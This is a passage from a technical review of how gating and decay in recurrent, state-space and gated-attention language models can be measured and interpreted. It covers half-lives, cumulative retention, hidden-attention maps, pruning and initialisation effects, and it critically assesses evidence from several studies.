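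The six histograms for the basic model may also leave out its upper layers. Liu and colleagues don't give the size of the models they plotted, but their two standard configurations have 12 and 24 layers. If the plotted model was one of these, the histograms cover at most the lower half.

### Half-life tables

A half-life reduces a gate to a single number of tokens. The reduction loses nothing when the factor is constant, as it is in the model of Liu (2026), in *SymbolicLight V1* (Ting Liu, who did not work on *GatedFWA*). This model has 194 million parameters in 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11, with 12 heads each. Every head keeps a state with the update

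h_t = a·h_(t-1) + (1 − a)·z_t

where z_t is the new input and a is a learned constant, different for each head but the same for every token. Next to this state, each block has an attention path that reaches back 256 tokens and also sees the first four tokens of the text. One could tabulate the constant decays of RWKV-4 and RWKV-5 in the same way.

Liu trained the model four times on three billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. The average factor rose from 0.915 in Block 0 to 0.949 in Block 11, which corresponds to half-lives of about 8 and 13 tokens. Individual heads had half-lives of 7.1 to 10.7 tokens in the first four blocks and 11.2 to 15.4 in the last two.

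This trend is small but consistent. Across all four runs, the highest factor of any head in Block 0 was 0.922 and the lowest in Block 11 was 0.940, so in every run, every head in the last block decayed more slowly than every head in the first. The runs differed in their random seeds and in part of the training objective, so the trend is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

Liu adds two warnings that apply to most tables of this kind. The half-life describes only the direct exponential decay of the state, not how long the language model remembers something. Each row also pools heads from four separately trained models, so its range may not match the range within any one model. If every head had a half-life of 7 tokens in one model and 10 in the other three, the row would show a range of 7 to 10 even though all heads within each model had the same half-life.

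The first warning matters because attention can still fetch information from 200 tokens ago, which has practically vanished from a state with a half-life of 13 tokens. The model also learns how to mix the two paths. The coefficient on attention is 0.49 in Block 0, 0.60 in Block 10 and 0.58 in Block 11, so the blocks with the slowest decay give the decaying state less weight. Liu points out that these coefficients aren't shares of influence, because one path's output may be much larger than the other's.

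No experiment in the study changes the learned decays. Liu trained reduced versions without the attention path or with a simpler output stage, but all of them keep the decaying state, so they provide little evidence of what that state contributes.

When the gate depends on the token, the half-life also depends on how the factors are averaged. Take the hypothetical full-stop head from the previous section, with factors of 0.98 and 0.2, and suppose that every sentence has 20 tokens including the full stop. The arithmetic mean of its factors is 0.941, which gives a half-life of about 11 tokens. But retention factors multiply, so the correct average is the geometric mean, about 0.905, which gives a half-life of 7 tokens. The head actually has a half-life of 34 tokens within a sentence and then loses four fifths of its contents at the full stop, which neither average shows.

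Averaging over heads can mislead even more. If one head keeps 0.5 of its state per token and another keeps 0.999, their half-lives are 1 token and 693 tokens. The two factors average about 0.75, which gives a half-life of 2.4 tokens, so a reader would conclude that the layer has no long memory.

### Heatmaps and token classes

A heatmap of tokens against channels or heads needs no averaging, but it shows only one text and as many units as fit on the page, and someone has to choose them. Long memory is also hard to see on it. To keep half of an old write over 16,384 tokens, a head needs a constant factor of about 0.99996 per token, which has the same colour as 0.99.

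Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, avoided the second problem by plotting cumulative retention, the product of the retention factors between two positions. Their model is a Transformer with full attention and one forget gate per head. The gate computes a retention factor f_t from the current input with a sigmoid. As in GatedFWA, the product of the factors since an earlier token scales the attention weight on that token. Lin and colleagues trained their main models, which have 760 million parameters, on about 48 billion tokens in texts of 16,384 tokens.

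The two heads shown come from different layers of the trained model. In one head, most products are close to zero, and attention stays on nearby tokens. The other decays much more slowly and attends to tokens across the whole text. The attention maps show only weights above 0.1, so they omit attention spread thinly over many tokens. A single model can thus contain both local and long-range heads, and a histogram or an average for the layer would obscure the difference.

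Lin and colleagues conclude that the model can learn to retain information over long contexts "when necessary". The maps support the claim about retention, since one head keeps distant tokens available, but they don't show that any prediction needed those tokens. The model as a whole seems to use distant text, because its loss keeps falling with position up to the full 16,384 tokens. In the recurrent models that Lin and colleagues trained for comparison, including Mamba-2, the loss began to flatten at around 5,000 tokens. These loss results don't show that the long-range head in the maps is responsible for the difference.

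A product near zero also has a different effect in a Transformer with a forget gate than in a recurrent state. The Transformer still stores every earlier token, and the gate only lowers each token's attention score. A product of 0.01 subtracts about 4.6 from this score. If the current token's query matches the old token's key strongly enough to add 4.6, the old token gets as much weight as it would have had without the decay. In Mamba-2, a product of 0.01 shrinks the stored content itself. A stronger query can magnify what remains, but it also magnifies the interference from everything else in the state.

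Lin and colleagues did not intervene on the heads shown in the figure, so this part of the study is also descriptive. They did compare their gate with ALiBi, an older method equivalent to a fixed retention factor for each head, and they report that input-dependent gates worked better. This comparison between separately trained models addresses whether it helps for the factor to vary from token to token, which the M²RNN experiments left open, but it does not show what the variation is for.

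Researchers often look for such a purpose by averaging the gate over a class of tokens, such as all full stops, line breaks or digits. The average can cover far more text than a heatmap, and it is the usual way to find heads that respond to boundary tokens, including the Mamba heads discussed in a later section. But it depends on the classes the researcher chose in advance. If a gate closes at line breaks between paragraphs and stays open at line breaks within a list, the average for "line break" could be about 0.5, even though the gate never takes that value.

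Token classes also overlap with other features. Full stops tend to come late in a sentence and before a capital letter, so a low average gate value at full stops could reflect the full stop itself, its position or the capital that follows. Comparing full stops with other tokens at the same position in the sentence, or using full stops that don't end a sentence, as in "Dr." or "3.5", would help separate these explanations.

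### A three-stage reading of average gates

*TextNCA* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) gives the most elaborate account of gate averages. It studies a language model of 30.8 million parameters that applies a small attention block 12 times, in three stages of four steps. All four steps of a stage share weights. Each position can attend to a window of 8 tokens in the first stage, 32 in the second and 128 in the third.

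A GRU-style gate controls how much each step changes the vector at a position. As in a standard GRU, the model keeps the share 1 − z of the old vector, and the reset gate r scales that vector inside the candidate. The steps here are steps of depth instead of time, so a low z means that a token's vector changes little from one depth step to the next. It does not indicate how long the model retains information from earlier tokens.

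Mittal and colleagues averaged both gates over all channels at every step. In the first stage, z was 0.60 at step 1, 0.39 at step 2 and 0.52 at step 4. It stayed near 0.30 through the second stage and rose to 0.62 by step 12. The reset gate fell from 0.98 at step 1 to about 0.30 in the last four steps. They inferred from these curves that the model first accumulates local context, then consolidates it, and finally rewrites it into a prediction.

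| Stage | Window | Average share kept per step (1 − z) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 tokens | 0.40 at step 1, 0.61 at step 2, 0.48 at step 4 | accumulating |
| 2 | 32 tokens | about 0.70 | consolidating |
| 3 | 128 tokens | falls to 0.38 at step 12 | rewriting |

The labels don't fit the numbers well. The model replaces almost the same share of the vector at step 1, labeled accumulation, as at step 12, labeled rewriting. The two steps differ mainly in the reset gate. Mittal and colleagues separately compare the vectors before and after each step, and they themselves call the first step the largest rewrite in the sequence.

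A channel that keeps 0.70 of its value at each of four steps directly retains only about 24% of the original, whereas "consolidating" suggests that the second stage leaves the vector mostly unchanged. The candidate may restore the same content, since it depends partly on the old vector, but we can't tell from the gate values. An average of 0.70 over channels could also mean either that every channel changes a little or that 30% change completely while the rest stay fixed.

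Mittal and colleagues offer evidence for the final stage. They applied the model's output layer to the intermediate vectors and measured how well these predicted the next token. The loss hardly moved in the first two stages, then fell by 5.8 nats over the last three steps. This fits the idea that the model turns its vectors into predictions late. However, the output layer was trained only on vectors from the last step, so earlier vectors may hold useful information in a form that this layer can't use. For example, a linear classifier identified the text's topic most accurately, at 81.7%, from vectors in the second stage.

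They also replaced the GRU gate with simple addition and retrained the model. Perplexity rose from 60.3 to 76.6, but the simpler version had 4.7 million fewer parameters, and the worse score doesn't favour accumulate-consolidate-rewrite over any other account of the gate. A direct test would hold z constant in one stage of the trained model and check whether losing accumulation, consolidation or rewriting produces a distinct kind of error.

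### Do lower layers forget and higher layers retain?

The GatedFWA histograms and the SymbolicLight half-lives support this rule, but the other models fit it less well. The rule sounds plausible because lower layers might handle spelling and phrases, which need only a few tokens of memory, while higher layers follow topics.

| Model | Measurement | Lower layers | Higher layers |
|---|---|---|---|
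| Character-level LSTM, 3 layers | saturation counts | mostly intermediate values | mostly near 0 or near 1 |
| GatedFWA | histograms of retention factors | wide spread, many low values | peak near 1 |
| SymbolicLight V1, 194M | half-life of constant decays | about 8 tokens | about 13 tokens |
| Forgetting Transformer, 760M | maps of two heads | no trend reported | no trend reported |

TextNCA is absent from the table because its gate acts across depth, not tokens. In the other models with a layer trend, the first layer retains its contents less strongly than some later ones. The models differ more in their upper layers. The LSTM's upper layers both keep and erase more decisively than its first layer, so "retain" describes only some of their gates. In SymbolicLight, even the slowest layers lose half of an old write within about 15 tokens. Their average factor of 0.949 would count as substantial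 forgetting in GatedFWA, where a token stays in the window for 512 steps. The trend has the same direction in SymbolicLight and GatedFWA, but the layers with a long memory differ.

The rest of the architecture also affects how much a gate forgets. When Liu and colleagues gave GatedFWA its extra routes to older text, the gates forgot more strongly overall. Keeping old tokens in the window may have mattered less once other parts of the layer could supply them, although nobody has tested this.

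Mittal and colleagues found a related effect when they replaced ordinary attention with a version that has decay gates. The change lowered perplexity from 140 to 129 in a model with a single window size, but raised it from 60.3 to 72.0 in the three-stage model. They suggest that decay helps most when the window is small and becomes a limitation in wider windows, where ordinary attention can already pick out the relevant tokens.

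All of these models learned to predict text, so we can't tell from their plots whether a pattern comes from the architecture or the task. The same trend recurred across the four SymbolicLight runs, but those runs shared an architecture and data. One could test whether the trend comes from the architecture by training the same network on tasks that make different demands on memory and checking whether the order of the layers changes. *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models* (2026) states in its title that the task can reverse the order in which layers encode state. If so, we can't tell from depth alone which layer holds the information a task requires.

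Such a reversal would still not answer the question for gates, because where a model encodes information and how slowly its state decays are separate measurements. A layer can have a half-life of a thousand tokens without storing anything the task needs. The answer can also be held in a layer with a half-life of ten tokens, if that layer writes it again every few tokens.

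## From gate values to what the model remembers

A gate plot shows how much of its old state a layer keeps at each step. It doesn't show what the layer still holds after a few hundred steps, but in a linear recurrence we can calculate that exactly by writing out the steps.

Take one coordinate of a Mamba channel. Let a_t be its retention factor at token t, b_t the factor that scales what it writes, and c_t the factor that scales what it reads out. The state starts at zero, so

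h_1 = b_1·x_1

h_2 = a_2·b_1·x_1 + b_2·x_2

h_3 = a_3·a_2·b_1·x_1 + a_3·b_2·x_2 + b_3·x_3

Every new token multiplies whatever is already in the state by one more factor. The output at token t is c_t·h_t, so the weight of token j in that output is

readout c_t × cumulative retention (a_(j+1)·a_(j+2)·…·a_t) × write b_j

Cumulative retention for what is written at token j starts at token j + 1, because the retention factor at token j acts only on what was stored earlier. If a head's factor drops to 0.2 at a full stop, the drop therefore doesn't shrink what the head writes about the full stop. A Mamba channel has N coordinates, so it sums N terms, each the product of a readout, a cumulative retention and a write. In a Mamba-2 head, the query-key match q_t·k_j replaces the readout and write.

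A head with a factor of 0.99 at each of the 100 tokens after a write still has 0.366 of that write at the end. A head with 0.999 at 99 of those tokens and 0.1 at the remaining one has only 0.091, although both heads average 0.99. If the second head's drop comes at token 50, a write at token 49 ends up at 0.095 of its strength and a write at token 51 at 0.952, so a head with an unremarkable average can lose most of one word and keep most of another nearby.

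For a given average, a product of positive numbers is largest when all the numbers are equal. Raising the mean retention factor to the power of the number of steps therefore gives an upper bound on cumulative retention, and the true value can be far lower. Experiments on LSTMs, described in a later section, found that mean forget-gate values do not determine what the network preserves. In Mamba, by contrast, each retention factor is exp(Δ·A), where Δ is the timestep. The product is exp(A × the sum of the Δs), so the average Δ over a given interval does determine the cumulative retention of a single coordinate.

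### Attention maps for a model without attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, arranged these weights in a grid with one row per output and one column per input. The grid has the same shape as a Transformer's attention matrix and can be plotted the same way. Its rows don't pass through a softmax (the function that makes attention weights positive and sum to 1), so entries can be negative. The entries also include the cumulative retention, which depends on all the tokens between j and t, whereas a query-key match in ordinary attention involves only two positions. Mamba also produces far more grids, since a small vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, each with N grids, while a comparable Transformer has three heads.

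To test whether the maps are informative, Ali and colleagues used them to rank the pixels of ImageNet photographs, then blacked the pixels out in order. If the ranking is good, a classifier's accuracy should fall quickly when the top-ranked pixels are removed first and slowly when they are removed last. With the raw maps, the area under the accuracy curve was 17.3 for Mamba and 20.7 for a Transformer when the top-ranked pixels were removed first (lower is better), and 34.0 and 40.8 when they were removed last (higher is better). Mamba did better on the first test and worse on the second, possibly because it is more sensitive to blacked-out patches, as Ali and colleagues suggest. The maps do pick out relevant parts of the image, but the dispute over attention weights applies equally to them.

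The grid also treats the gate values as given, although the tokens determine them. A full stop that clears a head's state may have a tiny entry in the grid and still change the next prediction considerably by removing what was stored. *Hidden attention* doesn't count this effect, but a derivative does. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) works out this derivative, which has two parts. One comes from what a token writes, and the other from how its gate rescales everything stored before it.

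The expansion is older than Mamba. In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) wrote the LSTM's cell state as a sum of all past candidate contents, each weighted by its input gate and every later forget gate. In a standard LSTM, the candidate content depends on the previous output, so these are not weights on single words. When Levy and colleagues removed that dependence and retrained the model, perplexity on a standard set of news text improved from 83.9 to 80.5. Removing the gates instead raised it to 140.9. The gated sum alone was evidently enough for a good language model of that period, which is a reason to take the gates seriously, but these results don't show what any particular gate is for.

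### What the product leaves out

Cumulative retention is only the middle factor of three. In Mamba, a small Δ protects old content but also weakens new writes. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports this trade-off in practice, with the average Δ falling when inputs repeated rapidly and rising when they repeated slowly. A row of retention factors near 1 may therefore come from a channel that stores something important or from one to which very little has been written.

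B and C may also matter more than Δ. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests an image classifier that combines Mamba layers with attention. Freezing Δ, B and C in a single Mamba layer, so that they no longer varied with the input, reduced accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. Freezing them in all the Mamba layers at once did a fifth to a third as much damage as disabling those layers. B and C, which govern writing and reading, accounted for most of this damage, and the split was the same in a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model tested on continuing a repeated random sequence. Both models are fairly small, but in each a plot of Δ would have shown the less important part of the selection.

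Later writes can cancel earlier ones. If token 5 adds 1 to a coordinate and 0.9 remains when token 50 adds −0.9, the coordinate becomes zero. The formula still gives both tokens a nonzero weight, but neither can be recovered from that coordinate. In a matrix state, interference between overlapping keys has the same effect more gradually.

Gated DeltaNet erases on purpose. Unrolling its update gives the contribution of token j to the output at t as

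β_j·v_j·k_jᵀ·M_(j+1)·…·M_t·q_t, where M_i = α_i·(I − β_i·k_i·k_iᵀ)

The retention factors are now matrices, so the product of the α values only partly determines how much of a write remains. With α = 0.99 for 100 tokens, as before, 0.366 of the write remains if no later key overlaps with k_j. If one later token has the same key and a write strength of 0.8, about 0.073 remains. After three such tokens, about 0.003 remains.

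Before the recurrence, a short convolution blends each token with the few tokens before it. If a head resets right after a name, the next write may therefore put some of the name back. After the recurrence, an output gate can suppress information that the state still holds. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the hidden-attention matrix to cover the convolution, the output gate and the normalisation in Mamba, RWKV and Griffin. It treats the gate and normalisation values as fixed multipliers once the model has computed them.

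Even this larger matrix describes only one layer. Information that a head in layer 5 forgets may already have reached layer 6, which can store it in a head that forgets more slowly. In a hybrid model, an attention layer can also retrieve it from an earlier position.

### Products near 0 and products near 1

Given these omissions, cumulative retention only puts an upper limit on an earlier token's influence, so a low value is stronger evidence than a high one. If the cumulative retention between two tokens is 0.0001, the earlier token contributes almost nothing along this path unless the write or the readout is enormous. Cancellation and an output gate below 1 can't make the contribution larger. The overwrite in Gated DeltaNet can't enlarge stored content either, so a near-zero product of the α values is just as conclusive there. A product of 0.98 rules out very little, because the layer may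 have written nothing at the earlier token, overwritten it since, or never read it.

*Adaptive Computation Pruning for the Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) bases a working method on the reliable half of this inference, that a token has little influence when its cumulative retention is very low. The Forgetting Transformer from the previous section has no recurrent state, but it scales its attention weights by the same cumulative retention. The method skips the computation for any pair of tokens whose cumulative retention is too small to matter.

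"Too small" needs a definition, because a strong match between query and key can make up for a lot of decay. Lin and colleagues use the fact that the model normalises its queries and keys, which caps every matching score at some number U in either direction. The current token always competes for attention with no decay at all. An old token can beat it on matching score by at most 2U, so its attention weight is at most e^(2U) times its cumulative retention. If L is the length of the text, it is safe to skip every pair whose cumulative retention is below

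ε / (L·e^(2U))

Each skipped weight is then below ε/L, and all the skipped weights for one token add up to less than ε, which is set to about 0.000045.

The threshold is strict. With an illustrative U of 10 and a text of 4,096 tokens, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. A head with a constant factor of 0.9 reaches it after about 364 tokens, so the method could skip most of that head's computation. A head at 0.99 needs about 3,800 tokens, nearly the whole text.

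Even so, the method removed around 70% of the arithmetic in the attention operation, in models of 125 to 760 million parameters trained on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Training ran roughly 10% to 35% faster. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in arithmetic because attention accounts for only part of the total, about 16% in the largest model at 4,000 tokens and 45% at 16,000. The loss at each position was almost the same with and without skipping. On a set of standard benchmarks, the 760-million-parameter models averaged 49.45 with skipping and 49.06 without it at 4,000 tokens, 49.34 and 49.75 at 8,000, and 49.06 and 49.20 at 16,000. Lin and colleagues attribute such differences to chance variation between training runs, which seems right because the differences go in both directions.

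The gate values implied that most long-distance pairs were irrelevant, and leaving those pairs out did no visible harm. The share of computation saved in each head is also a more principled basis for sorting heads than a colour map. In a 760-million-parameter model trained on 4,000-token texts, most heads either lost nearly all their computation or kept nearly all of it. The first group, the local heads, was larger and included every head in the first two layers. The other layers had much the same mixture as the model as a whole. This gives some support to the idea that the lowest layers forget fastest, but none to the idea of a steady trend in the layers above them.

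We learn little about the global heads from this result, because the experiment never removed the distant tokens that they keep accessible. We therefore don't know how many of these heads use those tokens.

### When a Mamba layer forgets exponentially

Mamba can hold information for as long as it likes if Δ stays near 0, which some researchers call freezing time. Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, spells out what happens when a layer fails to do this. Write λ for the size of A in one coordinate. Freezing fails if the average Δ over every relevant interval is at least some positive constant c. The cumulative retention over n tokens is then at most

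exp(−λ·c·n)

With λ = 1 and c = 0.01, at most 37% of a write is left after 100 tokens and 0.005% after 1,000. To retain more, the layer needs a long unbroken stretch of tokens with Δ near 0. Horbatko argues that this can go wrong when the layer can't distinguish important tokens from unimportant ones, because it then keeps or overwrites the wrong information.

Softplus never returns exactly 0, so on any single text every Mamba layer satisfies the condition for some c, however small. If λ·c is 0.00001, the bound allows 99% to survive 1,000 tokens, which is exponential forgetting only in a formal sense. One therefore has to measure λ·c·n for the coordinate and distance in question. Horbatko, who proposes a competing architecture, assumes failed freezing to compare the two in theory, so we can't infer from the definition alone how often trained Mamba models are in this state.

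*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* bounds a token's influence by powers of the largest retention factor that occurs anywhere. This bound requires no such assumption about the text, but it is often weak. If the largest factor is 0.9999, the bound shrinks by only about 10% over 1,000 tokens.

In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) plotted hidden-attention maps for five channels in the 12th layer of a 130-million-parameter Mamba trained on texts of 2,000 tokens. They counted a token as within a channel's reach if its weight was above 0.001. Some channels reached only nearby tokens, while others reached back over all 2,000, but their reach did not grow with the text when it was lengthened to 16,000 tokens.

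Small losses at each token compound over a long text. If Δ·|A| is 0.001 at every token, the retention factor is always 0.999, but 13.5% of a write survives 2,000 tokens and only about 0.00001% survives 16,000. A heatmap of the retention factor would look the same for a 2,000-token text and a 16,000-token text.

Their remedy requires no retraining. First they compute each channel's cumulative retention over the training length, averaged over its coordinates, and call the channel global if the result exceeds a cut-off. Then, in global channels only, they skip every token whose Δ is below a threshold. Skipping a token sets the retention factor to 1 and the write to 0, so the state does not change. They set the threshold so that the total decay over the long text roughly matches the total decay over a text of the training length.

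This roughly doubled the average score of two models on LongBench-E, a collection of 13 long-text tasks, and raised that of a hybrid by more than half. The half-life column in the table expresses the cut-off as a half-life for a channel that decays at a constant rate.

| Model | Cut-off for "global" | Half-life at the cut-off | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 10⁻³⁰ | about 20 tokens | 8.37 | 17.33 |
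| Mamba2-1.3B | 0.05 | about 460 tokens | 8.21 | 17.34 |
| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid) | 0.00001 | about 240 tokens | 11.43 | 17.82 |

Surprisingly, the cut-off for Mamba-1.4B allows a channel to count as global even if it loses half its contents every 20 tokens, which makes its cumulative retention over the training length practically zero. Ye and colleagues chose the cut-offs by trying eleven values on LongBench-E and keeping the one with the best average, so "global" means something like "worth filtering", and the LongBench-E scores are probably slightly inflated. On a separate benchmark, RULER, the hybrid's average at 16,000 tokens rose from 7.0% to 31.6%. On RULER's task of finding a passkey hidden among essays, accuracy at 32,000 tokens rose from 0% to 73%.

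This is better evidence than a plot, since changing the decay improved recall over long distances, as the account predicts. But skipping a token both prevents decay and keeps that token out of the state, so part of the gain could come from a less cluttered state. Setting the retention factor to 1 while leaving the write unchanged would separate these effects. The experiment also had no control that applied the same treatment to an equal number of randomly chosen channels. The closest is a test of different cut-offs on Mamba2-1.3B, where lowering the cut-off to 0.00001, which admits faster-decaying channels, reduced the score from 17.34 to 14.87. That is still far above 8.21, so the exact choice of channels seems to matter less than whether filtering is used at all.

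Filtering reduces accuracy on at least one task. When the hybrid had to name the most frequent words in a text, a RULER task, its accuracy at 16,000 tokens fell from 13.7% to 0.7%, possibly because a channel that skips tokens can't count them.

### Reading the state directly

Another approach is to set the gates aside and test what can be recovered from the state. Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, did this for LSTMs and GRUs that predict text character by character. They froze each network and trained a separate decoder for each layer and each distance back in the text. One decoder had to identify the second-to-last character, another the third-to-last, and so on.

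Recall fell steadily with distance, but it also depended on the character. A GRU trained on Shakespeare kept a comparatively good record of past q's although it predicted them poorly, while it predicted y's well but kept a worse record of them. In four-layer language models, recall got worse from the first layer to the last, the opposite of what a gate plot showing more retention in higher layers would suggest. Higher layers may keep their contents longer but hold less of the literal text because their input is already a summary. The information could also be there in a form that is harder to decode, although doubling the depth of the decoders for layers 3 and 4 improved recall by less than 5%. In a speech recogniser's encoder, the last layer had the better recall, so recall doesn't always get worse in the higher layers of an LSTM.

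Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tested how well a whole passage could be reconstructed from Mamba's final state. They ran frozen models of 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters over passages of 4 to 256 tokens and saved the final state, including that of the short convolution. They then trained a second Mamba, the decoder, to reproduce the passage starting from that state. They trained a new decoder for each passage length so that length would not confound the comparison.

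For the smallest model, the overlap between original and reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better, especially on the longer passages. The losses were uneven:

- Numbers went missing most. On news text the 130-million-parameter model omitted 50.8% of them, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model 22.7%.
- Among names, organisations fared worst, at 35.8% and 12.3%.
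- Mathematical passages of 256 tokens scored 41.6 with the smallest model, against 69.7 for ordinary web text.
- Tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7 at that length, and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English scored 65.3.
- When a passage consisted of one token repeated many times, the decoder usually got the token right, but beyond a length of 4 it could not reliably reproduce the number of repetitions.

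Hossain and colleagues link the losses to rarity in the training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct number occurs 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner (a word like "the" or "this") occurs about 16,000 times.

Some of this may come from the decoder, which is also a language model. It can fill in a missing "the" from the surrounding words but can't guess a missing 42, so a state that had lost both equally would still appear to have forgotten the number. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors could contribute, but argue that their method reproduces earlier findings about length and model size. That supports the overall trend more than the ranking of word types. Their most dramatic result, a score of 0.5 for 256 random number tokens against 66.5 for natural text, has a similar problem, because a random sequence contains far more information than a sentence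 of the same length. Comparing the random numbers with random words would have been fairer.

The evidence on position is also muddled. According to the study's text, tokens at the start of a passage are omitted up to six times as often as those at the end, which fits cumulative decay. But according to the figure caption, later positions have more errors. Both could be true, since a decoder that writes from left to right accumulates mistakes, but that makes errors by position a poor test of the gates.

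Hossain and colleagues don't report gate values in their main results, so any comparison with a gate plot has to rest on the formula. In a passage that contains "the 42", whatever the layer writes to a given coordinate at "the" is multiplied by the factor at "42", and then by the same later factors as whatever it writes there at "42". The number's cumulative retention is therefore slightly higher, so if the determiner survives and the number doesn't, the decay that follows can't be the reason. The difference has to come from how strongly the layer wrote each token, which coordinates it wrote to, interference from other writes, or the decoder's guesses. A plot of Δ might reveal a weak write at the number, but finding out what the layer wrote there requires analyzing the write itself, as a later section describes.

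## Learned patterns and patterns present from the start

Designers of recurrent models often choose the initial gate values so that some channels forget quickly and others slowly. A plot of the trained model can show the same spread even if training hardly changed it. A pattern can also come from a hard limit in the design, from dynamics that random gated networks already have, or from how often each token occurs.

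### Starting values

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derived the gate from a requirement about time. Suppose a network handles a text well, and someone then inserts nine blanks after every character. The content is the same but arrives ten times more slowly, and an ordinary recurrent network may no longer be able to learn the task. To cope, it would have to update its state at a tenth of the speed. Tallec and Ollivier wrote the network as a process in continuous time, dh/dt = tanh(…) − h, where the dots stand for the usual weighted sum of input and state. Slowing the text by a factor α multiplies the right-hand side by α. In steps of one token, this becomes

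h_(t+1) = (1 − α)·h_t + α·tanh(…)

If the text speeds up and slows down, α has to vary from token to token, and the network has to learn it from the input. The learned α is a gate, and 1 − α is the retention factor. The channel retains information for roughly 1/α tokens.

Designers who expect dependencies of up to T_max tokens can therefore start the channels with memories of up to that length. For an LSTM, Tallec and Ollivier draw the bias b_f of each forget gate at random and give the input gate the opposite bias:

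b_f = log(u), with u uniform between 1 and T_max − 1, and b_i = −b_f

They call this chrono initialisation. Since σ(log u) = 1 − 1/(u + 1), a T_max of 1,000 gives starting retention factors of about 0.5 to 0.999, or half-lives of 1 to 693 tokens. About 99% of the channels start above 0.9. Karpathy and colleagues counted a forget gate as right-saturated above that threshold, so by their measure almost every cell in the untrained layer would have a long memory.

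Tallec and Ollivier meant these only as starting values, so that a rare event could still change the timescale abruptly. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) points out that the biases of the two gates can also diverge during training. But the starting values affect what the network learns. On artificial tasks with dependencies of up to 2,000 steps, chrono initialisation usually did far better than standard initialisation. Where short dependencies dominated, it made little or no difference.

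Mamba's starting values have a similar spread. Gu and Dao start the N coordinates of each channel at A = −1, −2, …, −N. Δ typically starts between 0.001 and 0.1, a range that Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) also use for a small Mamba in *The RNN Homunculus*. With N = 16, half-lives in the untrained layer run from about 0.4 to 693 tokens. Where A = −1, a write falls to a thousandth of its strength after 69 tokens if Δ is 0.1, and after 6,900 if Δ is 0.001. The division into local and global channels that Ye and colleagues found in a trained Mamba could therefore come partly from its starting values.

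In M²RNN, Mishra and colleagues compute the retention factor of head n from a single number x_t, which depends on the token:

f_t = 1 / (1 + e^(x_t + β_n))^(α_n)

They draw α_n from a uniform distribution and β_n from a log-uniform one, separately for each head. At x_t + β_n = 0 the half-life is exactly 1/α_n tokens, so a head with α_n = 0.01 starts with a hundred times the memory of a head with α_n = 1. (The formula is Mamba's gate in another notation, with α_n in place of |A|.)

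RWKV-4 is a more awkward case because its starting values already contain a trend across layers. Bo Peng and colleagues, who introduced the RWKV architecture in a 2023 paper, start channel i of d in layer l of L, both counted from 0, at a retention factor of

exp(−exp(s)), where s = −5 + 8·(i/(d − 1))^p and p = 0.7 + 1.3·l/(L − 1)

Before training, 22% of the channels in the first layer have a factor above 0.9, compared with 59% in the last. The median factor rises from 0.40 in the first layer to 0.95 in the last.

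Peng and colleagues also plotted the trained factors of a model with 169 million parameters, sorted within each layer. Many factors in the first layer were close to 0, and several in the last layers were at or near 1. They took this to mean that the lower layers operate locally and the upper layers preserve information for longer. But the starting formula already produces a trend in the same direction, so the plot alone doesn't show that the model learned it. The factors closest to 1 are more informative because no channel starts above 0.993, a half-life of about 103 tokens. Any channel with a much longer half-life must have acquired it during training.

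### Limits built into the design

Training can in principle undo a starting value, but it can't undo a constraint. In the Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network, or HGRN, which Qin, Yang and Zhong introduced in 2023, the forget gate has a lower bound γ:

retention factor = γ + (1 − γ)·μ_t

Here μ_t is an ordinary gate between 0 and 1. The model learns γ for each layer, but the design forces γ to rise with depth, starting from 0 in the first layer. If γ reaches 0.9 in a high layer, a token can remove at most a tenth of what a channel in that layer holds. If every μ_t were 0.5, the average factor would be 0.5 in the first layer and 0.95 in the high layer.

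HGRN would therefore tend to forget in lower layers and retain in higher layers on any data, including random tokens. How steeply γ rises could still reflect something about language, because the model learns the steepness.

The GRU's single update gate is also a constraint of this kind. Strong writes coincide with strong forgetting in a plot of any GRU, and the model didn't need to learn this coordination.

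### Slow memory in random networks

Even without carefully chosen starting values, a gated network can have long memories before training. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, analysed large gated networks whose weights are all random. In their model, an update gate controls how fast each unit changes, and a unit whose gate is at 0 does not change. They calculated how quickly small disturbances of the state die out, which depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes changes near the current state. In their continuous-time equations, an eigenvalue near 0 belongs to a slow mode, a pattern of activity that fades slowly.

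Making the gate's sigmoid steeper, so that most gate values lay near 0 or 1, moved many eigenvalues towards 0. If the gate is a perfect switch, the share of eigenvalues at exactly 0 equals the share of closed gates. As long as the recurrent weights aren't too strong, disturbances then neither grow nor fade, and the network can add up its inputs and hold the total. Earlier models needed finely tuned weights to do this, but this network can do it with a wide range of random weights.

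An LSTM or GRU with switch-like gates and a few very persistent modes therefore may not have learned that combination. The theory applies less directly to Mamba or Gated DeltaNet, whose gates don't read the layer's own state. In those models, the slow channels present at the start come from initial values the designers chose.

Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026), in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked when a random LSTM or GRU becomes chaotic. Let g be the scale of the recurrent weights. Below a critical value g_c, activity dies out when there is no input, and above it activity becomes chaotic and information progressively degrades. If all channels of an LSTM have the same gate biases, their formula reduces to

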